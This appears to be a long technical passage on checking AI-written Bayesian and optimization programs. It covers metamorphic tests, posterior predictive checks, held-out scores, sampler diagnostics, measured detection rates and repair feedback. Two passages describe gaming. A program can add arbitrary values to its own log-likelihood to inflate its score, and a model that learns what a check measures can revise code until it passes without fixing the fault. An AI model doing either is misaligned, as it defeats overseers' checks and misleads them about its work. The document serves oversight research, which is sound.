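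The tests caught 56.1% of planted errors of the main kinds, such as missing or reversed constraints. An answer key would miss the errors in 1,321 faulty programs that happened to give the correct optimal value for the original numbers. Changing the numbers allowed the tests to flag 40.4% of these programs.

Li and Hai also prove which errors their tests can't detect. The tests miss an error that doubles every cost, but it is harmless because the best plan stays the same. A unit error in a single number is more serious. If the program multiplies one cost by ten, raising that cost still raises the total, so tests that change one number at a time generally pass. Swapping two interchangeable products can expose the error because the program applies the extra factor to only one of them. In the experiment, the tests caught 38.8% of these unit errors, nearly all through swaps.

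Without a trusted description of the model's structure, the tests' detection rate fell from 44.5% to 29.2% across all planted errors, including some that are undetectable in theory, and the tests no longer caught any missing constraints. The guarantee against false alarms also depends on assigning the right role to each number. When a language model assigned the roles, the tests flagged 155 of 562 AI-written programs whose best value matched the answer key. A review found real defects in about 23% of the flagged programs and traced the other flags to misread roles or labels. Bayesian relations carry a similar risk if an assistant decides which preconditions hold. For example, it might declare a time series exchangeable and then report a fault in a correct program.

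### Evidence on AI-written Bayesian code

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of how often metamorphic tests catch errors in AI-written Bayesian code, or how often they flag correct code. Xu and colleagues tested AI-written Bayesian programs, but they used SBC, sampler diagnostics, held-out predictive density and comparisons between the observed data and data simulated from the fitted model. The detection rates for optimization models may not apply to Bayesian code, because optimization programs have exact solutions and different kinds of error.

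Metamorphic tests would probably miss many of the faults that Xu and colleagues found in first drafts. A Poisson model fitted to over-dispersed counts would still pass, because its posterior stays the same when the data are reordered or split into batches, and equals the prior when the data are removed. The tests are better at catching implementation errors such as skipped observations, misplaced labels and repeated priors.

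## Checks against the observed data

A program that uses a Poisson model for over-dispersed counts can pass every check described so far, because those checks compare the program with the model it encodes, and none compares that model with the real data.

An overseer therefore also needs checks against the observed data. These aren't invariant checks in the strict sense, because a failure doesn't prove that the analysis contains a mistake. Every model is a simplification, so almost any model will fail some check given enough data. Whether the failure matters depends on the purpose of the analysis.

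### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model:

1. Choose a test quantity $T$, such as the variance or the number of zeros.
2. Draw a parameter value from the posterior and use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one. This simulated dataset is a replicate.
3. Repeat step 2 a few thousand times and compute $T$ for each replicate.
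4. Find the tail probability, which is the share of replicates where $T$ is at least as large as in the observed data:

$$u = \Pr\{T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\}.$$

A value near 0 or 1 means the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect. The check reuses the existing posterior draws, so it needs little computation compared with fitting the model.

Suppose 100 counts have a mean of 4, a variance of 12 and 11 zeros, which is typical of the over-dispersed counts described earlier. With an almost flat prior, the Poisson program gives the rate a posterior mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its replicates then compare with the data as follows:

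| Test quantity | Observed | Middle 95% of replicates | Tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 12.0 | 2.9 to 5.3 | Below 0.0001 |
| Number of zeros | 11 | 0 to 5 | Below 0.0001 |

Fitting sets the Poisson model's only parameter to match the mean, so the mean can't reveal the fault, but the variance and the number of zeros do. A negative binomial model with the same mean and variance would produce about 11 zeros on average, so it should pass all three checks.

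Counting the zeros can also reveal a fault that the mean and variance don't show. Suppose a third of the units can never have an event and the rest follow a Poisson distribution with mean 6. The counts again have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, but about 34 in 100 are zeros. A negative binomial with that mean and variance would produce only about 11 in 100. The usual remedy is a zero-inflated model, which has a separate probability for the extra zeros.

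Xu and colleagues use the same four quantities for most programs: the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros. Jarma and colleagues automate similar textbook advice for count models. One of their tests requires the observed number of zeros to fall within an interval computed from the replicates.

A fixed list will miss faults that affect none of its quantities. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose the quantities instead. Given the program and a description of the dataset, but not the data, it wrote 24 test quantities as Python functions. Ordinary code then computed the tail probabilities and adjusted them for the number of tests. For a model of radon in houses, one quantity was the difference in spread between basement readings and the others, which a single overall spread would conceal. The team also had a language model compare predictions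 with data without any tests. These critiques often led to revised models with irrelevant variables.

### Tail probabilities under a correct model

Tail probabilities under a correct model aren't always close to uniform, although Xu and colleagues describe them as approximately uniform. They tend to cluster around 0.5 because fitting pulls the model towards the same data that the check then compares it with. A threshold of 0.05 therefore won't necessarily flag 5% of correct models, as it would if the tail probabilities were uniform.

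The earlier example with a standard normal prior and one observation shows how large this effect can be. After an observation $y$, the replicates have mean $y/2$ and variance 1.5. If $y = 4$, they average 2, and 5.1% of them exceed 4, so the model narrowly passes at a threshold of 0.05. But under the prior, the probability of an observation of 4 or more was only 0.23%. The threshold therefore flags about 0.2% of correct models instead of 5%, and it misses real conflicts between the prior and the data.

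Posterior predictive checks can also flag correct models too often. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, 2014) proves that a threshold of $\alpha$ can flag as many as $2\alpha$ of correct models, or 10% when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The construction uses a test quantity that depends on the parameters as well as the data. The paper also notes that other choices of test quantity can keep the tail probability arbitrarily close to 0.5.

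Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, gives one example on each side. In the first, the prior for a mean has a standard deviation of 100, and a single observation with a standard deviation of 1 is 500. This value is very unlikely under the prior, but the posterior mean is 499.95 and the tail probability is 0.486, so the model passes the check. Gelman considers this appropriate because the posterior is good. The conflict between the prior and the data would matter if the analyst wanted a Bayes factor, which depends heavily on the prior.

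In Gelman's second example, the low sensitivity is a problem. A dataset should have 1,000 values, but 990 are missing and the program fills them in from the model. A check on the skewness of all 1,000 values will almost always pass, because the model generated 99% of them. Computing the skewness from only the 10 observed values avoids this, so an overseer should find out whether an assistant's check includes filled-in data.

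Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, attributes the dispute to a difference between wanting to reject models at a specified rate and wanting to explore how a model fails to fit. A pipeline that automatically accepts or rejects AI-written programs is used for the first purpose, so the lack of uniformity matters more there.

One remedy is to recalibrate the tail probability. Hjort (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, proposes a double simulation, which simulates many datasets from the prior and the model, computes a tail probability for each, and finds where the real data's tail probability falls among them. In the example with $y = 4$, this changes the tail probability from 0.051 to 0.0023. The method usually requires refitting the model to every simulated dataset, and it doesn't help if the test quantity is insensitive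 to the fault. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) gives a case where the recalibrated values are uniform whether the data are normal or come from a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

That paper recommends checking the model against data left out of the fit. Leave-one-out checks fit the model to all observations but one, then compute the predicted probability of a value smaller than the one left out. Repeating this for every observation gives a set of probabilities that should be close to uniform. But any two fits share nearly all their data, so the probabilities depend on each other. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that standard tests of uniformity therefore reject too rarely, and they provide tests that allow for the dependence.

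### Held-out predictive density

Held-out predictive density also uses data left out of the fit, but it needs no test quantity. With $n$ held-out observations and $S$ posterior draws, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_i \mid \theta_s)\right).$$

The inner sum averages the density of one observation over the posterior, so the score accounts for uncertainty about the parameters. A higher score is better.

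The true distribution has the best expected score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 scores $0.7\log 0.7 + 0.3\log 0.3 = -0.611$ on average. A cautious forecast of 0.5 scores −0.693, and an overconfident one of 0.9 scores −0.765. The general result, Gibbs' inequality, follows from the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$. If $p^*$ is the true density and $p_M$ is the program's predictive density, then

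$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\log\frac{p_M(y)}{p^*(y)}\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\frac{p_M(y)}{p^*(y)} - 1\right] \le \int p_M(y)\,dy - 1 = 0.$$

The last step requires the program's density to integrate to one, so the overseer should run a normalization check first. *AutoStan*, for example, computes the score from log densities that the AI-written program outputs. If a hand-coded normal density omitted the factor $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, the score would rise by 0.92 nats per observation, about six times the margin that Xu and colleagues allow. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) points out that probabilistic languages typically let a program add any value to its own log-likelihood. Computing the score with separate code removes this risk.

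A wrong model can also outscore the correct one by chance, especially after many attempts on the same test data. In one *AutoStan* experiment, the agent's best model scored 0.003 nats better than the true distribution on 200 held-out observations. In another, adding a bend to a linear relationship improved the agent's score by 0.010 nats. *AutoStan* attributes both results to mild overfitting and suggests cross-validation or changing the test data periodically.

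### Baselines in place of a reference program

A held-out score means little by itself. For continuous data, it also depends on the units of measurement. The overseer needs another score to compare it with, but a reference program that could provide one is rarely available outside a benchmark.

Xu and colleagues try two substitutes. The first is a simple regression that uses the same predictors and takes only a few lines of code. If an elaborate Bayesian program predicts much worse than this regression, it probably has a fault. The second is the best score from a small library of standard models. Both improved detection in their benchmark, and the library improved it more.

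A comparison with a baseline can miss a fault that the baseline shares with the program. For the counts with mean 4 and variance 12, a Poisson regression would score about the same as the faulty Poisson program. Including the negative binomial in the library of baselines would reveal the shortfall of about 0.40 nats.

Flexible prediction software can also serve as a baseline. *AutoStan* compares its programs with TabPFN, a neural network that was trained on synthetic tables and predicts a full distribution without a hand-written model. On a regression problem with outliers, the agent's first draft scored 0.91 nats below TabPFN, and its final program scored 0.02 nats above it. Scoring below such a baseline doesn't always indicate an error. As Gelman notes, a continuous model fitted to data with only a few possible values may estimate averages well but predict individual observations poorly.

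### Checks on the sampler

All these comparisons assume that the draws represent the program's posterior, so the overseer should look at the sampler diagnostics first. The statistic $\hat R$ measures whether the chains agree. If $W$ is the average variance within the chains and $V$ is the variance of the chains' means, then for long chains

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + V/W}.$$

The two stuck chains in the earlier example stayed near 0.5 and 0.8. If each has a standard deviation of 0.05, then $V = 0.045$, $W = 0.0025$ and $\hat R \approx 4.4$. If both were stuck near 0.8, $\hat R$ would be close to 1 even though neither had converged, so the chains should start from widely separated points. Modern versions also split each chain in half, which helps reveal a steady drift.

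The effective sample size allows for the resemblance between successive draws. For $N$ draws, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t \ge 1} \rho_t},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. If the correlation is $0.9^t$, then 4,000 draws are worth only about 210 independent ones. In the 7-in-10 example, this would raise the standard error of the posterior mean from 0.002 to about 0.009.

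Divergences can locate a problem that the other two statistics miss. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the parameter values as the position of a moving particle and traces its path in small steps. The particle's total energy should stay constant, and the sampler reports a divergence when numerical error changes the energy drastically.

The hierarchical model written as `theta ~ normal(mu, tau)`, known as the centred form, often causes divergences. For a normal distribution with standard deviation `tau`, the usual stepping rule becomes unstable when the step exceeds twice `tau`. A step of 0.4 therefore works where `tau` is 1 but fails where `tau` is below 0.2. The sampler uses one step size for the whole posterior, so it may barely explore the region of small `tau` and overestimate the differences between groups. The non-centred form samples `z` instead, whose prior has the same width for every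 value of `tau`.

Xu and colleagues' centred program produced 104 divergences, nearly 9% of draws if the run used their standard 1,200. Its $\hat R$ of 1.15 means that the chains' means varied by more than half the standard deviation within a chain.

A warning doesn't show that the statistical model is wrong. In *AutoStan*'s regression with outliers, the agent used a mixture of two normal distributions, one for ordinary readings and one for outliers. Different chains assigned the outliers to different distributions, giving an $\hat R$ of 1.52. Fixing the standard deviation of the outliers at 10 solved the problem. Xu and colleagues left mixture models out of their main results because the sampler failed even on the correct program.

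### What good predictions can hide

A prediction that is too wide can cover the data and hide a mistake. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) analyses a normal model with a fixed standard deviation, using the mean of held-out data as the test quantity. By its formula, with a 5% threshold and a large sample, the check flags the model 33% of the time if the assumed standard deviation is half the true one, but only about 0.01% of the time if it is twice the true one. More data won't raise that lower rate. Testing the variance instead would expose both mistakes.

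Ignoring groups can have a similar effect. Suppose group means vary with a standard deviation of 3, and readings within each group vary with a standard deviation of 4. A model without groups estimates a single standard deviation of 5, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$, and reproduces the overall mean and spread. But it gets the spread of the group averages wrong. With 25 readings per group, it predicts a standard deviation of 1 for these averages, while the actual figure is about 3.1. A baseline regression that also ignores the groups would not reveal the problem.

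Two models can also make identical predictions but imply different causes. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.6. In one model $x$ affects $y$, and in the other $y$ affects $x$. Both give the same joint distribution, so no posterior predictive check or held-out score can distinguish them. But if someone sets $x$ to 2, the first model predicts that $y$ will average 1.2, and the second predicts no change in $y$.

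Jarma and colleagues cite a real case of this kind, a 2014 gene expression study in which differences between species were mixed up with differences between sequencing batches. If each species had its own sequencing batch, a species effect and a batch effect would predict exactly the same data.

Choosing the model with the best predictions can make a causal estimate worse. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Adding patients' post-treatment blood pressure to the model may improve its predictions on held-out data, but it will remove much of the drug's estimated effect.

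An analysis can also fit its data well and answer the wrong question, as the simple comparison did in the exam example from Gelman and colleagues. A model fitted only to patients who completed a treatment may accurately predict results for others who complete it, but that accuracy doesn't answer a question about everyone who started.

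## Measured detection rates and false alarms

Xu and colleagues planted faults in Bayesian programs to measure how often checks catch them. They wrote 20 pairs of programs, each with a correct version and a faulty version that still compiles and runs. The pairs cover 14 types of misspecification and, by their count, ten model families, from linear regression to time series. They fitted both versions in each pair to ten simulated datasets, which gave 200 faulty fits and 200 correct ones. A check's detection rate is the share of faulty fits it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct fits it flags.

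Their experiment with programs that language models wrote from scratch can't provide these rates. They used held-out density to decide which programs counted as misspecified, so the same data can't show how well held-out density detects them.

### Results by check

| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Execution test | 0% | 0% |
| SBC alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
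| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out density alone, compared with the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Posterior predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a simple regression as a baseline | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus the best of a small library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| The same, plus the correct program as a reference | 88% | 2% |

Held-out density and the other checks tend to catch different faults. Posterior predictive checks and sampler diagnostics together flagged 62% of the faulty fits, and held-out density flagged 59%, with an overlap of 33%. Adding held-out density to the other checks therefore raised the share of faulty fits caught from 62% to 88%.

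An overseer who had the correct program wouldn't need the check, so the realistic range for detection is 62% to 78%. Even 78% may be optimistic for unusual analyses, because the correct programs in the benchmark are mostly standard models, which a library of standard models is likely to contain. The baseline matters most for faults that a reader couldn't find in the code without seeing the data. For those, detection was 57% with no baseline, 79% with the library and 93% with the correct program.

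The rates are also less precise than they would be with 200 independent fits, because the ten datasets from the same pair of programs tend to give the same result. If all 200 fits were independent, the 95% interval around 62% would run from 55% to 69%. If the ten datasets for each pair always agreed, there would be only 20 independent results, and the interval would run from about 40% to 80%.

Xu and colleagues also combined the diagnostics into a single score by dividing each one by its limit and taking the largest ratio. This score, which uses the correct program as a reference, is higher for a random faulty fit than for a random correct one 97% of the time. A threshold that flags 1% of correct fits catches 76% of faulty ones, and one that flags 5% catches 91%. When they chose the threshold on a random half of the fits, it caught 80% of the faulty fits in the other half, with 1% false alarms.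 Most of the 20 faults would appear in both halves, however, so this doesn't show how the threshold would perform on new kinds of fault.

The failed diagnostics often indicate the type of fault. Xu and colleagues wrote a simple rule that uses them to guess which of seven types a fault is. Its first guess was right for 61% of the detected faults, and one of its first two guesses was right for 77%. It often confused over-dispersion, a prior that excludes the true value, and a prior that conflicts with the data, since all three can make the predictions too narrow.

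### Why execution tests score 0% and SBC scores 5%

Execution tests have a 0% detection rate by definition, because every faulty program in the benchmark runs and returns finite numbers. Xu and colleagues call them unit tests, but programmers usually use that term more broadly. A test that simulates over-dispersed counts and requires the fitted model to reproduce their variance is also a unit test, and it would catch the Poisson program. Jarma and colleagues ran posterior predictive checks and parameter recovery in Pytest, a common unit-testing tool for Python.

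SBC did no better than chance, flagging 5% of both the faulty and the correct fits. But the benchmark includes few of the errors SBC is designed to catch. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, the program being tested also generates the simulated data, so a Poisson program receives Poisson counts and passes. Only one of the 20 faults, the centred hierarchical model, is an inference error. It accounts for 5% of the faulty fits, so even a perfect version of this check would have detected only about 5% of them.

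SBC would do better with an independent generator. Suppose an overseer asks for a negative binomial model and writes a matching generator, but the assistant writes a Poisson model, which is now an implementation error. For the counts with mean 4 and variance 12, its nominal 95% intervals contain the true mean only about 74% of the time. In 50 simulations, the overseer should see about 13 misses instead of two or three.

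The best evidence on implementation errors comes from the case studies by Modrák and colleagues, in which SBC detected implementations that ignored data, missed correlations or used a wrong Jacobian. They also tested a subtler fault, adding a small random shift to an otherwise correct posterior in each simulation. The shift lowers the calculated coverage of a 95% interval only to about 91%. All the test quantities eventually revealed the shift, and those based on the likelihood did so noticeably sooner than the parameters themselves. The studies show how a typical run develops as simulations accumulate, but they don't repeat the runs often enough to give a detection rate.

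### Hard cases and excluded models

With the correct program as a reference, the combined checks caught nearly every fault of most types. Detection rates were lower for missing group structure (80%), stochastic volatility (56%) and a link error (26%). These figures come from very few fits. For example, 56% is what five detections out of nine would give.

In a stochastic volatility model, the size of random fluctuations drifts over time, as it does for share prices. The faulty program assumes a constant variance, so its replicates can match the overall mean and spread of the data without reproducing the clusters of calm and turbulent periods. A test quantity that measures this clustering, such as the correlation between the sizes of successive movements, is more likely to reveal the fault.

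The link error replaces an S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line, clipped to the allowed range. The two are very close in the middle. For example, where the curve gives a probability of 0.731, a line that touches it at the centre gives 0.75. The difference amounts to about 0.001 nats per observation, far below the threshold of 0.15. A programmer can see this fault by reading the code, so a low detection rate matters less here than for faults that depend on the data.

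Xu and colleagues left four kinds of model out of their main results. The sampler failed to converge for finite mixtures and a small Bayesian neural network, even on the correct program. Gaussian processes, which model smooth unknown curves, didn't fit the general method for computing held-out density. The fourth kind had two parameters that the data couldn't separate, and a weak prior made the fault harmless. Xu and colleagues call the 2% false-alarm rate a lower bound because they excluded the mixtures and the neural network.

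All of the false alarms in the main results seem to have come from the sampler diagnostics, since posterior predictive checks and held-out density had none. Whether they were really false depends on whether the diagnostics are meant to detect coding mistakes or unreliable results, because a correct program can still give wrong results if its chains haven't mixed. An overseer deciding whether to trust the results would want the warning, but one who treats it as proof of a coding mistake may make the assistant rewrite correct code.

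Posterior predictive checks raised no false alarms on the 200 correct fits, which is consistent with how their tail probabilities tend to cluster around 0.5. The checks flag a fit when a tail probability is below 0.01 or above 0.99. If the probabilities were uniform, each test quantity would flag about 4 of the 200 fits.

AI-written samplers also fail diagnostics much more often for some statistical models than for others. When Zou and colleagues applied their checks only after the code was finished, 15 samplers passed the code checks and then failed at runtime. Eleven of these were for three of the 16 models: a Gaussian process, a model with abrupt changes over time and a mixture model. Difficult posteriors may explain part of this, but not all, because samplers written with the checks switched on passed for all three models.

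### Textbook checks as automated tests

Jarma and colleagues studied whether the checks that statisticians usually make by eye can run automatically. They took 17 properties from Richard McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking* and wrote a pass-or-fail rule for each. One rule automates parameter recovery, and another compares the posterior with the prior to see whether the data added any information. They applied the rules to 59 PyMC models from the textbook, PyMC's documentation and the benchmark collection posteriordb.

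Some of these properties are useful warnings but not invariants. One rule requires the posterior to have a single peak, but the posterior of a correct mixture model often has several, because swapping the labels of its components leaves the fit unchanged. Another rule flags strongly correlated predictors, which are a feature of the data rather than a sign of a mistake in the program.

The study doesn't give detection rates either. Jarma and colleagues chose models to match each property and made sure every property had at least one model that passed and one that failed. This shows each rule can separate a good example from a bad one. Of the resulting 123 tests, 72 passed and 51 failed.

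They did measure how often a verdict changes when the code and data stay the same. Fourteen of the 17 properties could in theory give different verdicts, because they depend on random draws, but only six tests did so in 200 runs. Three of the six compared the prior with the posterior, two checked for a single peak, and one checked whether the posterior was symmetric.

A verdict becomes unstable when the true value is close to the threshold. The symmetry rule, for example, allows the mean and median to differ by at most 0.1 posterior standard deviations. Suppose the true difference is 0.08, so the model should pass. For a roughly normal posterior, 4,000 independent draws estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.012, and the model wrongly fails about 5% of the time. If the draws are correlated and only as informative as 400 independent ones, it wrongly fails about 30% of the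 time. This may be why all six unstable tests involved complex models, which are harder to sample.

Jarma and colleagues chose the number of runs using a method from *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025). The method builds on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every possible outcome. If a test gives its rarer verdict 3% of the time, the chance that this verdict never appears in 200 runs is about 0.2%, but the chance rises to 13% if the test gives it 1% of the time.

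A test can fail on every rerun and still be a false alarm. Rerunning a parameter recovery test on the same simulated dataset changes the sampler's random draws but barely changes the estimated posterior. If a correct 95% interval misses the true value on that dataset, it will probably miss it in all 200 runs. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires new simulated datasets.

### Ordinary mutations seldom create statistical faults

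Software engineers often assess a set of tests by mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small changes to working code and counts how many the tests catch. Jarma and colleagues did this to models that had reliably passed, using Cosmic Ray, a Python tool with 161 kinds of mutation, such as replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. This produced 3,797 altered models and 4,273 test runs.

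Most of the altered models crashed. For 141 of the 161 kinds of mutation, more than 70% of the runs ended in an error. When an altered model ran and passed its tests, Jarma and colleagues compared its distributions with the original's or inspected it by hand. The mutation had not made a significant difference in any of these cases.

Replacing one number with another caused more test failures than any other mutation (133), but Cosmic Ray made this change 1,526 times. Most of the failures in the whole experiment came from one property, which checks that a model has the right number of components for its categories. Having the wrong number of components is closer to an ordinary programming error than to a posterior that is wrong without any obvious sign.

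A conventional mutation score would therefore be a poor measure of statistical checks. If crashes counted as catches, even a test that only checks whether the program runs would look effective. To measure how well checks detect silent errors, the mutations must keep the program running but change its distribution, such as by confusing a variance with a standard deviation or deleting a prior. Xu and colleagues wrote their faults by hand for this purpose, but most were misspecifications. A comparable benchmark of implementation errors in Bayesian programs would be a better test of SBC and metamorphic relations.

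### How many analyses that pass are still faulty

With measured rates, an overseer can calculate how likely an analysis is to be faulty after it has passed. If $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of analyses that were faulty to begin with, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

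Suppose that 300 of 1,000 analyses are faulty, and the checks have a detection rate of 62% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. They flag 186 of the faulty analyses and 14 of the 700 sound ones. Of the 800 that pass, 114 (about 14%) are faulty. With a detection rate of 78%, about 9% of the analyses that pass are faulty.

The estimate that 14% of passing analyses would be faulty depends on the detection rate, which is uncertain. It would be 21% if the true rate were 40%, and 8% if it were 80%, the ends of the wider interval above. The base rate of faulty analyses matters as much. At 62% detection, 6% of passing analyses would be faulty with a base rate of 15%, and 26% with a base rate of 47%. These base rates are the lowest and highest misspecification rates that Xu and colleagues found in programs written from scratch.

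The calculation also assumes that the faults resemble those in the benchmark. Planted faults are often large, and milder ones are harder to detect. In data analysis more broadly, checks can miss many errors. The agent that Yan and colleagues built validates its work while it runs, but 28% of the results it delivered were still silent errors.

A check with a higher detection rate isn't always more useful, because it may flag many more sound analyses. Li and Hai compared several ways of checking optimization models, using 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones. Besides their own metamorphic tests and the method that cuts capacities to a thousandth, they asked language models to judge whether each model was correct. The last two columns below apply their rates to a pool in which 30% of the models are faulty:

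| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty share of models that pass | Faulty share of flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic tests | 48% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Capacity-cutting method | 79% | 57% | 17% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 87% | 53% | 11% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge, majority of five answers | 93% | 12% | 3% | 77% |

The capacity-cutting method catches many more faults than the metamorphic tests, but the models that pass it are hardly more likely to be correct, because it also rejects more than half of the correct models. The metamorphic tests' 48% detection rate understates their performance, because 24 of the faulty models had harmless faults. In 12 of these the objective was doubled, and in the other 12 an added constraint changed nothing.

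The models that pass DeepSeek's check include the fewest faulty ones, but about a quarter of its flags would be wrong, and it gives no proof to help an overseer tell which. Most of its false alarms were on correct models that allow fractional quantities, which it flagged for not requiring whole numbers. Li and Hai suggest acting first on the failures that the metamorphic tests can prove, and treating the language model's other flags as advice.

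False-alarm rates measured on a benchmark may not hold in real use. When DeepSeek gave a single answer for each model, it flagged 20% of the correct models in this comparison. On 5,769 AI-written models, it flagged 36% of those whose best value matched the answer key. Some of the flagged models were faulty and had reached the right value by luck, so 36% overstates the false-alarm rate, but probably not by enough to explain the whole increase.

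### The effect of running many checks

Adding checks raises the detection rate if they catch different faults, but it also raises the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose an overseer runs ten independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and together they detect 78% of faults. About 18% of sound analyses will fail at least one check ($1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$). If 30% of all analyses are faulty, only 65% of the flagged ones would be faulty, compared with 94% if the overall false-alarm rate were 2%.

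The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the overall rate at 2%, each of the ten checks gets a rate of 0.2%. The stricter threshold makes faults harder to detect. If a fault moves a test statistic by three standard errors, a single check catches it about 75% of the time at the 2% level, but only 46% of the time at the 0.2% level. Doubling the number of simulations would raise the detection rate at the 0.2% level to 88%.

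The correction works only if each check's false alarm rate is no higher than stated. Gandy and Scott applied it to the five test quantities in their Geweke test, but the checks on some of these quantities individually flagged a correct sampler about 30% of the time. The correction therefore couldn't bring the overall false alarm rate down to the intended 1%.

Checks on the same fit are rarely independent. Modrák and colleagues found that test quantities with the same inputs tend to deviate together, so the correction is less urgent than it would be for the same number of independent quantities. When the dependence is known, simulation can set the limits more precisely. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications* (2021) does this for plots that compare the ranks of several chains. If one chain has too many high ranks, the others must have too few. The method simulates this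 dependence and adjusts the bands so that all the curves stay inside them at the intended rate, such as 95% of the time.

Looking at one check repeatedly has a similar effect. Modrák and colleagues plotted SBC results for a correct program as the simulations accumulated. Occasionally a test quantity crossed the 5% threshold for failure, usually slightly, and later recovered. An overseer who stopped at the first crossing would have rejected a correct program. Fixing the number of simulations in advance avoids this, as does a sequential procedure like Gandy and Scott's, which accounts for the repeated looks.

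### Error types and checks

The table below shows which checks can catch which errors. Entries marked with an asterisk rest at least partly on an experiment, and the others rest on argument alone. "Yes" means a well-chosen version of the check normally catches the error, and "partly" means it catches the error only in some cases. The simulation column covers interval coverage and SBC, and assumes the generator correctly encodes the intended model. Sampler tests, such as the ratio identity and the exact rank test, are for hand-written samplers. Predictive checks include posterior predictive checks and held-out density.

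The first three errors are misspecifications, the next five are implementation errors, and the last two are inference errors. Execution tests catch any of the ten only if the program crashes or returns invalid numbers. Coherence checks apply only to probabilities that a model states directly, so the table has no column for them.

| Error | Normalization | Simulation | Sampler tests | Metamorphic tests | Predictive checks | Sampler diagnostics |
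|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson model for over-dispersed counts | No | No* | No | No | Yes* | No* |
| Constant variance for data with changing volatility | No | No* | No | No | Partly* | No* |
| Good predictions, wrong causal question | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Missing correction for a cutoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Wrong Jacobian | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
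| Wrong or missing prior | Partly | Partly* | Partly* | Yes | Partly | No |
| Variance and standard deviation confused | No | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Partly | No |
| One observation skipped | Yes | Partly* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty update in a hand-written sampler | No | Yes* | Yes* | Partly | Partly | Partly* |
| Chains that have not mixed | No | Partly* | No | Partly | Partly | Yes* |

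## Repairing flagged analyses and keeping the checks independent

When a check flags an analysis, the overseer can send the result back to the language model that wrote the analysis and ask for a correction. Experiments by Xu and colleagues show that statistical diagnostics help many models repair their programs, and that telling a model its program passed an execution test makes a repair less likely. But if the feedback reveals what a check measures, the model can revise its program until it passes without correcting the fault.

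### Repairing planted faults

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues tested 15 language models on programs containing eight of the planted faults from their detection benchmark. Nearly every model corrected the four faults that were visible in the code, such as a noise level fixed at 0.05, regardless of the feedback it received. The main comparison therefore used the other four, which a reader can't recognize without the data: a normal likelihood for data with outliers, a Poisson likelihood for over-dispersed counts, a plain Poisson for counts with extra zeros, and the centred form of a hierarchical model.

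Each language model could revise its program up to three times. Before each revision it received the task description, the current program and one of three messages:

- With no feedback, the message stated only that the program might be misspecified and asked for a corrected version.
- With test feedback, the message reported that the program had passed its execution test.
- With diagnostic feedback, the message gave the statistical results and explained them in plain language, for example that the spread of the data was far outside what the program predicted. It didn't name the remedy.

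Each of the 228 matched cases used the same language model, fault and random seed in all three conditions. The model repaired the analysis in 46% of cases when given diagnostics, 36% when given no feedback, and 27% when given the passed test. In 42 cases it succeeded with diagnostics but not without feedback, and in 19 the reverse happened. If diagnostics made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The gap between no feedback and the passed test would be about as unlikely to occur by chance.

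These calculations treat the 228 cases as independent, but the cases all come from the same four faults, so the results may not carry over to other faults. The diagnostics that supplied the feedback were also used to decide whether a program counted as repaired, which could bias the results in their favour. They included a comparison with the correct program's held-out score, which an overseer wouldn't have.

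### Repairing programs written from scratch

The second experiment used faulty programs that the language models had written themselves. Here Xu and colleagues judged each repair only by comparing its held-out density with that of the correct program. They also added three kinds of feedback. The results cover 98 faulty programs from seven models, leaving out the weakest ones:

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
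|---|---|
| Statistical diagnostics | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| General checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% |
| Summary of the data, with the news that all tests passed | 46% |
| No feedback | 46% |
| Execution test passed | 36% |

The reviewing model was given the program and a summary of the data, but not how the fitted program failed. Review did 13 points worse than diagnostics (p = 0.029), which is weaker evidence than there is for diagnostics beating the other kinds of feedback. The p-values may also be too small, because the 98 faulty programs may include repeated runs. At the error rates in the same study, 45 programs from each of seven models would produce only about 70 faulty ones.

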